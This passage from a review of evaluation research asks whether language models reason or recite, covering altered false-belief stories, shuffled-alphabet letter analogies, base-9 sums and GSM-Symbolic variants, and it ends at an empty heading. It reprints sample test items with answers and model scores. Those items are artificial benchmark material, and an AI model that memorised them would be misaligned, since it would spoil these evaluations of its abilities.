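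The sceptical presumption is reasonable as a rule about who has to provide the evidence, but it becomes a problem if no evidence could overturn it. If a model can pass every variation and still lack theory of mind, the dispute is about its internal processes, and more stories won't settle it. Understanding as an ability requires less, and a model that handled a wide range of new variations would have it. Keller and Eisenmann criticise a related argument, that models must be repeating patterns because their training objective is simple. They think this argument rests on a misunderstanding of what optimisation can produce.

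### The same changes on more stories

Ullman gave one example of each change. Shapira and colleagues applied his changes systematically to Kosinski's stories, writing up to four altered versions of each. Their paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner.

In the stories about a moved object, GPT-4 scored 97.5 per cent on the standard version. It scored 83 per cent when someone told the character about the move and 69 per cent when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored zero when the containers were transparent or when "on" replaced "in". An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had scored 67 and 71 per cent on those two versions. The newer model may have learned the usual plot more firmly, though there were only 73 questions across the five versions.

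In the label stories, a model might follow an even cruder rule and always answer with the food named on the label. This gives the right answer in the standard story and in stories where the label is accurate. Most of the models did well on the latter. The rule fails when the container is transparent, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored only 18.8 per cent on those stories. Guessing between the two foods would give a score of about 50 per cent, so these two models had a strong preference for the label.

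### Adding one missing step at a time

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out where the models went wrong. To answer correctly, a reader has to infer that people can see into a transparent container, that someone reading its label will probably look at the container, and that someone who looks will recognise what it contains. Using their method, SCALPEL, they wrote these inferences into the story one at a time and checked which ones helped.

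In one of Pi and colleagues' fourteen stories, a woman finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers ran every version of every story twenty times on each model.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
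| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| The story adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that the character looked at the container helped, but both models still scored below chance. Adding that she recognised the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90 per cent, about the same as Kosinski had reported for it on the unaltered task.

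That last sentence might have helped for some other reason, such as putting more words between the label and the question or mentioning the character's mind. So the researchers tested two control wordings, using GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had been using. In one, the woman looks at the container and "recognizes what it says", which is almost the same sentence but about the label. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent. In the other, she "visualizes what is inside", which mentions both her mind and the contents but doesn't say that she knows what they are. GPT-4 scored 56 per cent.

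These results are evidence against the simplest form of memorisation. A model that always answered with the label would have kept answering "jam", because the label was still there. So would a model that recognised the plot and recited its usual ending. Pi and colleagues (2024) argue in a first version of their paper that, because their additions preserve the test's format, a model that only matched the format should not have changed its answer. GPT-4 did change its answer, mainly when the new sentence was relevant to what the character knew.

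The results don't show that GPT-4 had a robust theory of mind. The sentence about recognising the contents nearly gives the answer away, and the first version of the paper acknowledges that "recognizes" may be too strong a hint. Just mentioning "what is inside" in the second control raised the score by 36 points, so some of the improvement probably came from drawing attention to the ice cream. The remaining 34 points are harder to explain that way.

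Researchers also disagree somewhat about what GPT-4 was missing. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the result to a gap in its knowledge of the world, because a model that has never seen a transparent bag finds it harder to infer what someone looking at one will notice. But spelling out that anyone could see inside the container didn't help at all. Spelling out the step from looking at something to knowing what it is helped most, and that step concerns the mind at least as much as the bag's material. Pi and colleagues regard it as a crucial part of theory of mind. They conclude that the models did more than match patterns but fell short of what people can do.

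### What else the test requires

Task demands are another possible reason for the failures. Psychologists who study children have long had to allow for them, because a child may fail a test when the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024) argue in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that these demands can also hide a language model's abilities.

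Researchers tested thirteen open models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, on easier and harder measures of the same ability. For grammar, the harder measure was to ask a model which of two sentences was more grammatical. The easier one was to compare the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. The models generally did better on the easier measure, so some had picked up distinctions that they couldn't report when asked. For number patterns, choosing from a list of answers was easier than writing the answer out.

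The gap between the two measures tended to be larger for smaller models, and this difference was statistically significant in three of the four kinds of task. The exception was trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Failure on a demanding test is therefore weaker evidence against a small model than against a large one. The same worry applies to letter-string tests, where a model may also have to count.

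Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from difficulty, using arithmetic as their example. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult without changing what it tests. Turning the sum into a word problem adds a new demand, because the model must also interpret a story. This distinction exposes a weakness in Ullman's comparison, since going from 5 × 5 to 213 × 261 only makes the multiplication longer, while going from an opaque bag to a transparent one brings in facts about materials and eyesight.

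GPT-4's scores on the moved-object stories fit this explanation fairly well. It did worst on the two changes that depend on what a character can see, and much better on the phone call and the question about Mark. But whether working out what someone can see is an extra demand depends on what the test is meant to measure. If theory of mind includes knowing that people learn things by looking, then missing this is a failure of theory of mind.

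Ullman has since acknowledged the problem of task demands. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that altered stories are more complicated than the originals and can contain misleading cues. One story in Shapira and colleagues' set says that a hard drive contains audio files "yet, confusingly" has a label for video files. Those words suggest that somebody will be confused. A new engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her to ignore the label, but a reader who expects a story to have a point may still conclude that the label fooled her.

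People find the altered stories harder too. Strachan and colleagues gave them to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues add that the models did significantly worse than the people, so the difficulty of the stories doesn't fully explain the models' failures. But the human results do show that "trivial" was an untested guess about human performance. Testing people on the same questions should be routine, and Hu and colleagues recommend it, along with control questions for each extra demand.

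Hu and colleagues also think that the two sides in this debate often mean different things by theory of mind. Researchers who say that models have it usually mean that the models' answers match people's, while those who deny it usually mean that the models don't reach their answers the way people do, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer the second meaning, partly because of what they call "training away". They imagine a multiplication program that is just a lookup table. Whenever it gets a problem wrong, its developers add the right answer, so its score improves without any change in its method. Something similar could happen if a company trains its model on published failures, so they recommend testing open models whose weights stay fixed.

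### Models of 2025

Ullman expected later models to pass his variations, and by 2025 many did. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of his eight changes, because the originals might have been in the training data. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. In another, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase.

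Models received full marks for a right answer with a sound explanation and half marks for a near miss or a later correction. The table shows the share of the available marks each model received. The label column covers eight questions, and the other columns cover only two each.

| Model | Label stories, all four changes | Moved object: transparent containers | Moved object: "on" instead of "in" | Moved object: character is told |
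|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok-3-mini | 88% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 69% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

The transparent bag no longer caused much difficulty. Three of the four reasoning models received full marks on both questions about it. With reasoning switched off, Claude said that Jake would believe his own false label, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind.

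Every model still failed with *on* and *in*. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the flower listed the events correctly, called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues considered whether Claude had simply matched the story to a familiar test, but favour another explanation. They think a person who pictures the room sees at once that a flower on top of a suitcase is visible, whereas a model working from words needs several steps to reach that conclusion.

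That may be part of it, but benchmark results they reprint from another team suggest that models also tend to treat a character's belief as false. The benchmark consists of reworded stories in the style of the Sally–Anne test, and in some of them the character's belief is true. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, was right 99.5 per cent of the time when the belief was false and 28.5 per cent when it was true. A model that treated every belief as false would score 100 and 0. DeepSeek R1 was more balanced, at 77 and 59.5 per cent, so the tendency isn't equally strong in all reasoning models.

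Recent models can also do more with false beliefs than finish a familiar story. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would lead someone to hold a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than the human participants, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score did not differ significantly from theirs. Memorising the ending of the Sally–Anne test would help little with that kind of planning.

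GPT-5 therefore did better than people at creating false beliefs, yet failed to infer that Adu would notice a flower on a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues had no human comparison group, so it isn't clear how many people would have made the same mistake. A tester could use the SCALPEL method to investigate the models' error, first adding that Adu looks around the room, and then that he sees the flower on the suitcase. If a model still predicts that he will go to the chest after the second addition, difficulty picturing the room can't be the reason.

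## Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Puzzles made of letters depend on little more than the order of the alphabet, whereas the stories about bags and baskets depend on facts about glass, labels and eyesight. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed the letter puzzles in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying analogy, the ability to see the same pattern in two situations whose details differ. He and Melanie Mitchell, who worked with him on computer models of analogy, also wanted to keep arithmetic out. Their rule, quoted in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), was that no puzzle should depend on facts such as *t* coming eleven places after *i*.

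A typical puzzle is *abcd → abce; ijkl → ?* A solver can work through it in four steps:

1. Compare the first two strings. Three letters stay the same, and *d* becomes *e*.
2. Describe the change in a way that could apply to other letters. In the alphabet, *e* comes after *d*, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one.
3. Find the matching part of the new string, which is its last letter, *l*.
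4. Apply the rule. The letter after *l* is *m*, so the answer is *ijkm*.

The second step allows more than one result, because "replace the last letter with *e*" also fits the example and gives *ijke*. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) describes such answers as literal but valid. Most people answer *ijkm*, and researchers usually count only that answer as correct.

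A model could also have memorised the answer. Only 22 runs of four letters, from *abcd* to *vwxy*, have another letter after them in the alphabet, so fewer than 500 puzzles of exactly this kind exist.

### The same puzzle in a new order

Changing the alphabet removes that possibility. Here is one that two of the researchers in this debate used:

*xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse*

The puzzle is now *xylk → xylw; tnjr → ?* The solver follows the same four steps as before. The last letter changes from *k* to *w*, and *w* comes after *k* in this alphabet, so the rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after *r* is *q*, so the answer is *tnjq*. Only the order of the alphabet has changed, and the solver can see the new order.

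Wrong answers are informative too:

| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
|---|---|
| tnjq | The right rule in the new alphabet |
| tnjs | The right rule, but in the ordinary alphabet |
| tnjw | The literal rule, "replace the last letter with *w*" |

The answer *tnjs* would have been right before the change, like the old total in the sum about Mia's apples. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to order 26 letters, so no model can have stored the answers for more than a tiny fraction of those orderings.

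### GPT-3 against the students

The debate began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. Harder versions added what the researchers call generalisations, where the second string differs from the first in some further way, such as running backwards (*lkji*), doubling every letter (*iijjkkll*) or using numbers.

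GPT-3 did better than the students overall, mainly because of the puzzles without generalisations. Both did worse as the number of generalisations grew, and they tended to do badly on the same kinds of puzzle (a correlation of 0.7). GPT-3 also did well on puzzles that required carrying a pattern over from letters to words (such as *abc → abd; cold cool warm → ?*). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training or worked examples for the task.

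Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, doubted that the problems were new. Webb's team had acknowledged during peer review that several web pages discuss letter-string puzzles. When Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example of such a puzzle, it produced some, though they call this circumstantial evidence because ChatGPT had more training data than GPT-3.

They then shuffled the alphabet into the order shown above and made the letters move two places instead of one, so that *xylk* became *xylb*. On puzzles with both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent on four of the six types. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, whose answers use only letters already in the string. The 121 University of Washington students who tried the new puzzles did about as well on them as on the originals, though Webb had expected people to find them much harder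 too.

Shuffling the alphabet and changing the step size at the same time leaves some doubt about which change lowered GPT-3's accuracy. Its accuracy also fell on most problem types when only the step size changed. With the shuffled alphabet and steps of one place, it kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy on every type except replacing the first letter with the one before it. The low scores therefore reflect both changes.

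### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Solving letter-string problems in a shuffled alphabet is a counterfactual task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in work on testing language models. The paper treats a task as a function f_w that turns an input into an output under a set of conditions w. The default conditions are the ones assumed in most text, such as base ten for arithmetic. A counterfactual task keeps the general procedure f and replaces w. A model that has learned the procedure should do about as well under the new conditions, while one that has learned only the default version should do worse.

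Their simplest example is the addition of two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. In 27 + 35, the units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the units digit is 3 and the 1 carries. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A model that added in base 10 instead would answer 62.

A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the new conditions. For base 9, they ask which number comes next. The number after 38 is 40, because 8 is the highest digit. If a model passes the check but fails the task, it is less likely to have misunderstood the instruction.

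The table shows GPT-4's scores on 1,000 sums in each base and on 200 check questions.

| Base | Sums, answered directly | Sums, worked step by step | Naming the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, but it got most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in text because programmers use them, than in bases 9 and 11, which are the closest to base 10. This suggests that its skill depended partly on how often it had seen each base.

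The check also shows which failures to set aside. An early version of Anthropic's Claude got 0.2 per cent of the base-9 sums right, and only 47.5 per cent of the check questions. It may have failed the sums simply because it didn't understand what base 9 was.

GPT-4 did worse under the changed conditions in all eleven of the study's tasks. In one, it had to give the coordinates of three objects from their compass directions. Working step by step, it placed all three correctly 98 per cent of the time on an ordinary map and 9 per cent of the time on a map turned through 180 degrees, even though it always correctly identified which way the new directions pointed. When only north and south changed places, it scored 71 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that such maps may be more familiar, since some programming tools draw the vertical axis upside down.

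Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum, and their results fit that description. GPT-4's step-by-step score in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent when they put sixteen worked examples before the question. Sixteen examples can't cover thousands of possible sums, so GPT-4 must have been able to follow much of the procedure once it had seen it. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained, but they concede that a counterfactual task may be harder than the original. They hypothesise that people would cope with changed rules if they had enough time.

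### Moving up to twenty letters

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell applied Wu's approach to letter strings in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They also had people solve the altered puzzles, and they extended the work in a larger study later that year.

For the larger study, Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people online and gave each fourteen puzzles. Some puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, and others used one in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had moved, with seven different alphabets for each number of moved letters. A further set replaced the letters with symbols in a fixed order. The researchers gave the same kinds of puzzle to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and always printed the alphabet above the puzzle.

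The table shows the average scores across all these alphabets, including the ordinary one.

| Solver | No generalisation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well whichever alphabet they had. The models' scores fell as the alphabet became less familiar, and fell furthest with symbols. The contrast is weaker on the harder puzzles. People also did much worse when a puzzle combined symbols with one generalisation, and with three generalisations everyone did poorly, even in the ordinary alphabet. The case against the models therefore rests mainly on the first column. (The last two columns leave out symbols, as does GPT-3's score with one generalisation.)

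Swapping only two letters of the alphabet can leave the answer to a puzzle unchanged. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's sample prompts, *b* and *u* are swapped and the puzzle is *aucd → auce; ijkl → ?* The answer is still *ijkm*, and a model could reach it without using the new alphabet, so alphabets with more letters out of place are a better test.

Many of the human "errors" were reasonable answers. Lewis and Mitchell examined a sample of wrong answers to the simpler puzzles and found that 39 per cent of the human ones followed another valid rule, such as the literal one, compared with 22 per cent for GPT-4 and 6 per cent for GPT-3. Counting those answers as correct would raise the human score from 75 to roughly 85 per cent and GPT-4's from 45 to roughly 57 per cent, so the gap would hardly change. The adjusted scores are only estimates, because the sample did not reflect how often each kind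 of puzzle produced errors.

Some of the models' other mistakes look more like recitation. GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, or just continued the sequence. Very few people made these kinds of mistakes.

Lewis and Mitchell also checked comprehension by showing each model an alphabet and asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 could follow the new alphabet. It named the next letter correctly every time, even where the letters had moved, and the previous letter 97 per cent of the time. With symbols it made no mistakes in either direction. Where letters had moved, GPT-3.5 scored 95 per cent on the next letter and 75 per cent on the previous one. GPT-3 scored 82 per cent on the next letter, but became unavailable before the researchers could ask about previous letters.

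### Whether the difficulty is counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation for the low scores. They argued that a solver has to convert the letters of a shuffled alphabet into positions by counting along a list, which language models were known to do badly. On this view, counting is a task demand separate from analogy, so the low scores are weak evidence about how well the models reason by analogy.

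To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They didn't mention positions or tell it to use code, but it often wrote a short program that numbered the letters. In the example above, *xylk → xylw* becomes 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 5, and *tnjr* becomes 9 10 11 12. The same change gives 9 10 11 13, which converts back to *tnjq*.

GPT-4 with code did about as well as people. Neither the 2024 analysis (P = 0.496) nor the version published the next year (P = 0.92) found a reliable difference in accuracy. P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two were equally accurate. This doesn't prove that they were equal, especially as the 2024 analysis included only 120 puzzles for GPT-4 with code.

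The published version, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), adds several controls. GPT-4 without code solved 21.7 per cent of the puzzles. The version with code solved 22.5 per cent when told not to use any, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the two systems. Plain GPT-4 did better when asked to think step by step, but still much worse than both the people and the version with code. When asked how many places apart two letters were, using distances of up to two in either direction, GPT-4 was right 10.8 per cent of the time.

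That last result seems to conflict with GPT-4's perfect score on naming the next letter. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, but their questions also differ in what they require. A model can name the letter after *r* just by finding *r* in the list and copying the next letter. To say how far apart *k* and *w* are, it has to find both and express the distance between them as a number.

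Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check covers the puzzle's fourth step, in which the solver applies the rule to *r*, but not the second, in which the solver sees *k* turn into *w* and has to recognise that *w* comes next. Webb's test of distances is closer to the second step, so the check doesn't fully answer the argument about counting.

Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver can see which letter follows *b* without working out that *b* is the sixth letter. The solver needs to understand "next" and apply it to the list on the page. They add that counting positions is exactly the sort of arithmetic that Hofstadter wanted to exclude. Recognising how two things are related is a large part of analogy, so a failure to recognise that *w* follows *k* is hard to dismiss as a side issue. GPT-4's score on the distances is a little odd, because random guesses between −2 and 2 would be right about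 a fifth of the time. The wording of the question may have caused some of the errors. A tester could avoid numbers by asking whether *w* comes immediately after *k* in the alphabet shown.

Two of Lewis and Mitchell's other results also count against the explanation. If counting were the main problem, short lists should be easier than long ones, yet the models did worst with the symbol alphabets, which had only ten items in the simplest puzzles. (These puzzles used only two of the six kinds of change, so the comparison isn't exact.)

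The other result comes from digit matrices, which Webb's team invented so that no model could have seen them before. Each is a three-by-three grid of numbers with one missing, for example 2 2 2, 5 5 5, and 6 6 followed by a gap. Webb's team always put the gap at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it, GPT-4's score fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 per cent. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, and replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to its score. Counting along an alphabet can't explain this drop, but the format might, since filling a gap at the end is close to continuing a text, which language models are trained to do.

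Webb and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that numbering the letters in their code experiment turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one. The pattern 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 5 may well have been in the model's training data. They answer that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 found this restatement by itself. Finding it is a real ability that a lookup table of letter puzzles wouldn't have.

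However, letting GPT-4 use code changes what the experiment measures. Shuffling the alphabet was meant to test whether a model could find and apply the rule in unfamiliar material, but with code, GPT-4 did this on ordinary numbers. It could solve these puzzles with code but usually couldn't without it, even when it wrote out its steps. These results are consistent with a model that had a usable idea of "next" in familiar sequences but had trouble transferring it to a new one. If understanding means getting the right answer across an open range of cases, GPT-4 with code came much closer to it than GPT-4 alone.

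### Newer models

All these scores are now historical. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 during the debate, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason in steps. The title of the journal version of their study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), refers only to the family of models they tested.

*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compares somewhat later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. The puzzles used only simple changes that children could be expected to follow, and each appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. Lewis and Mitchell report that the models again did poorly compared with people on the unfamiliar versions. None of the models was a reasoning model either.

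A reasoning model can number the alphabet in its written steps, much as GPT-4 did with code. If it then answers correctly, the dispute about what numbering the letters proves will apply to it too. A tester could reduce this problem by reading the steps, or by asking for an immediate answer as a comparison. The shuffled alphabet should also be new. Webb's team reused Hodel and West's, which was already public. Its being public doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4, which solved only about a fifth of the puzzles without code, but the alphabet and many puzzles based on it have now been online for years.

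### Following the rule inside a model

Another way to tell whether a model is applying a rule is to look at how it produces the answer. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025), which Webb co-wrote, traced how language models continue simple patterns of words. For example, if a prompt contains "cat dog cat" and "sun map sun", followed by "pen cup", the next word should be "pen", because the pattern is ABA.

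The researchers found three stages, each carried out by a group of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. In the early layers, some heads turn the words into abstract labels, here A and B, according to how the words are related. In the middle layers, other heads continue the pattern of labels and predict A. In the later layers, a final group finds "pen", the word that A stands for in the current line.

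Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed this circuit in three small open models as the number of examples in the prompt increased. With one example of the ABA pattern, Google's Gemma 2-2B was right 17 per cent of the time. Wessel then copied the outputs of the circuit's heads from a run with ten examples into the run with one, and accuracy rose to 88 per cent. Copying the outputs of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit instead gave an accuracy of 9 per cent.

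In another test, Wessel copied only the outputs of the middle-stage heads, taking them from prompts with the same pattern but entirely different words. In Meta's Llama 3.1-8B this worked as well as using matching words, with 83 per cent correct in both cases, so its heads were carrying information about the pattern rather than particular words. The transfer was only partial in the other two models, where some of what the heads carried depended on the words.

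Wessel also examined letter strings, but only in the ordinary alphabet, and traced the circuit in Gemma alone. The puzzles replaced either the last letter with the next one in the alphabet or the first letter with the one before it. The leading heads in the middle and final stages were the same two as for word patterns. With more examples, the effect of the leading middle-stage head grew about fivefold. The first stage relied on different heads, which makes sense if recognising that one letter follows another is a different task from recognising that two words are the same.

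Gemma did much worse on puzzles that used the previous letter than on those that used the next one. With two examples, it solved 18 per cent of the former and 89 per cent of the latter. Nearly all the difficulty was in the letter that had to change. GPT-3.5 showed a milder version of the same weakness in Lewis and Mitchell's check. One possible reason is that text usually lists the alphabet forwards, so a model may have partly memorised letter order as a sequence that is hard to reverse.

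The tracing is evidence against the idea that these models only match a puzzle to a stored answer, since part of the machinery that handles letters also handles patterns of arbitrary words. It doesn't settle the dispute about shuffled alphabets, because Wessel didn't trace that case. With the ordinary alphabet, the first stage can use an order the model learned in training, but with a shuffled alphabet it would have to take the order from the prompt. Wessel also didn't try copying outputs between runs for letter strings. Doing both would show whether a failure like GPT-4's begins when the model recognises which letter comes next, or later, when it applies the rule.

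## School sums and documents with the names changed

Shuffling the alphabet changes a rule but keeps the same kind of material. A test can also do the opposite and keep every step of a problem while replacing its names and numbers, much like the edits to the sum about Mia's apples.

Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They need only the four basic operations of arithmetic, usually in several steps. GSM8K became a standard benchmark, so its questions have had years to spread across the web.

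### One template, many sums

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. For each question they marked the names and numbers that could vary, set a range for each number, and wrote down the conditions that keep the problem solvable. A program then drew new values 50 times per template to produce 5,000 questions.

In one template from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a woman gets out toys for a child. The question gives the number of blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, and the total number of toys after she buys a tube of bouncy balls. To find how many balls were in the tube, the solver adds the first three numbers and subtracts the result from the total. The two versions below are made up, but they follow the template's rules.

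| | Range in the template | Original | New version 1 | New version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | any name | Sophie | Priya | Hannah |
| Child | nephew, cousin or brother | nephew | cousin | brother |
| Blocks | 5–100 | 31 | 46 | 12 |
| Stuffed animals | 5–100 | 8 | 27 | 73 |
| Stacking rings | 5–100 | 9 | 18 | 35 |
| All toys | 100–500 | 62 | 211 | 216 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 85–200 | 14 | 120 | 96 |

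The researchers tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples first and having it write out its steps. In a further test they added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
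| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Twenty-two of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The largest drop, 24 points for Gemma 7B, may be a misprint, because the full results list the same score on the new versions for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned variant, which had scored 17 points lower on the originals. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

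The irrelevant sentence lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Several models scored about the same even after being shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra sentence, although some weaker models improved a lot.

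### Larger numbers and small samples

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* questions the smaller drops on two grounds, the first being that they may be due to chance. Each model answered only 100 original questions, so its score on them is a rough estimate of its accuracy. Phi-3.5-mini's 88 right answers are compatible with a true accuracy between about 80 and 93 per cent, a range that includes its score of 82.1 per cent on the new versions.

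The second is that the new sums are harder. The toy template cannot produce the problem it came from, because 62 toys and 14 bouncy balls both fall below the permitted ranges. The critics measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition, and used the results to estimate how often each would do all three calculations in the toy problem correctly. For Phi-3.5-mini the estimate was 82.1 per cent with the template's ranges and 86.6 per cent with smaller, more realistic numbers. This 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. But it comes from a single template, and for Llama 3 8B the gap was less than one point.

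Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to their critics in a later version of their paper. Their own significance test had treated the score on the originals as exact, and by that test nearly all the drops were significant. They accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument. Nearly every model's score moved in the same direction, but the models all answered the same questions, so most of the scores would have moved together anyway if larger numbers made the new versions harder.

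Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis lets each template have its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one hard question don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight models showed a significant change. They also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, and once they allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. But with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points is easy to miss, so the other twelve models may also have had one.

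Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples to find out what had gone wrong in each of the eight models. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples began by listing the known quantities, so it had probably been losing track of which number belonged to what. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. They concede that they inferred all these causes from the models' answers and didn't look inside the models.

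The loss of 30 to 60 points from adding an irrelevant sentence is not due to chance, so it needs a different check. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated that test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting sentences and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 passed. For example, a sentence about officials later reclassifying three of a player's baskets as two-pointers failed because it could well change his total.

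On the full set, the models lost about as much accuracy as in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed, they lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The GPT-4o version tested was already current when the original paper came out, so progress in AI is unlikely to explain its recovery. The later paper concludes that models act on the extra sentence because people seldom mention a detail for no reason.

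That explains the basketball sentence well but the kiwis less well, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. The filter may also have kept mostly sentences that are easy to ignore, such as a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. A second model judging the same sentences would have kept 36 per cent of them instead of 12, and the losses were negligible on those too. A tester who adds a distracting sentence should therefore first ask some people to solve the altered question.

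### Problems nobody had published

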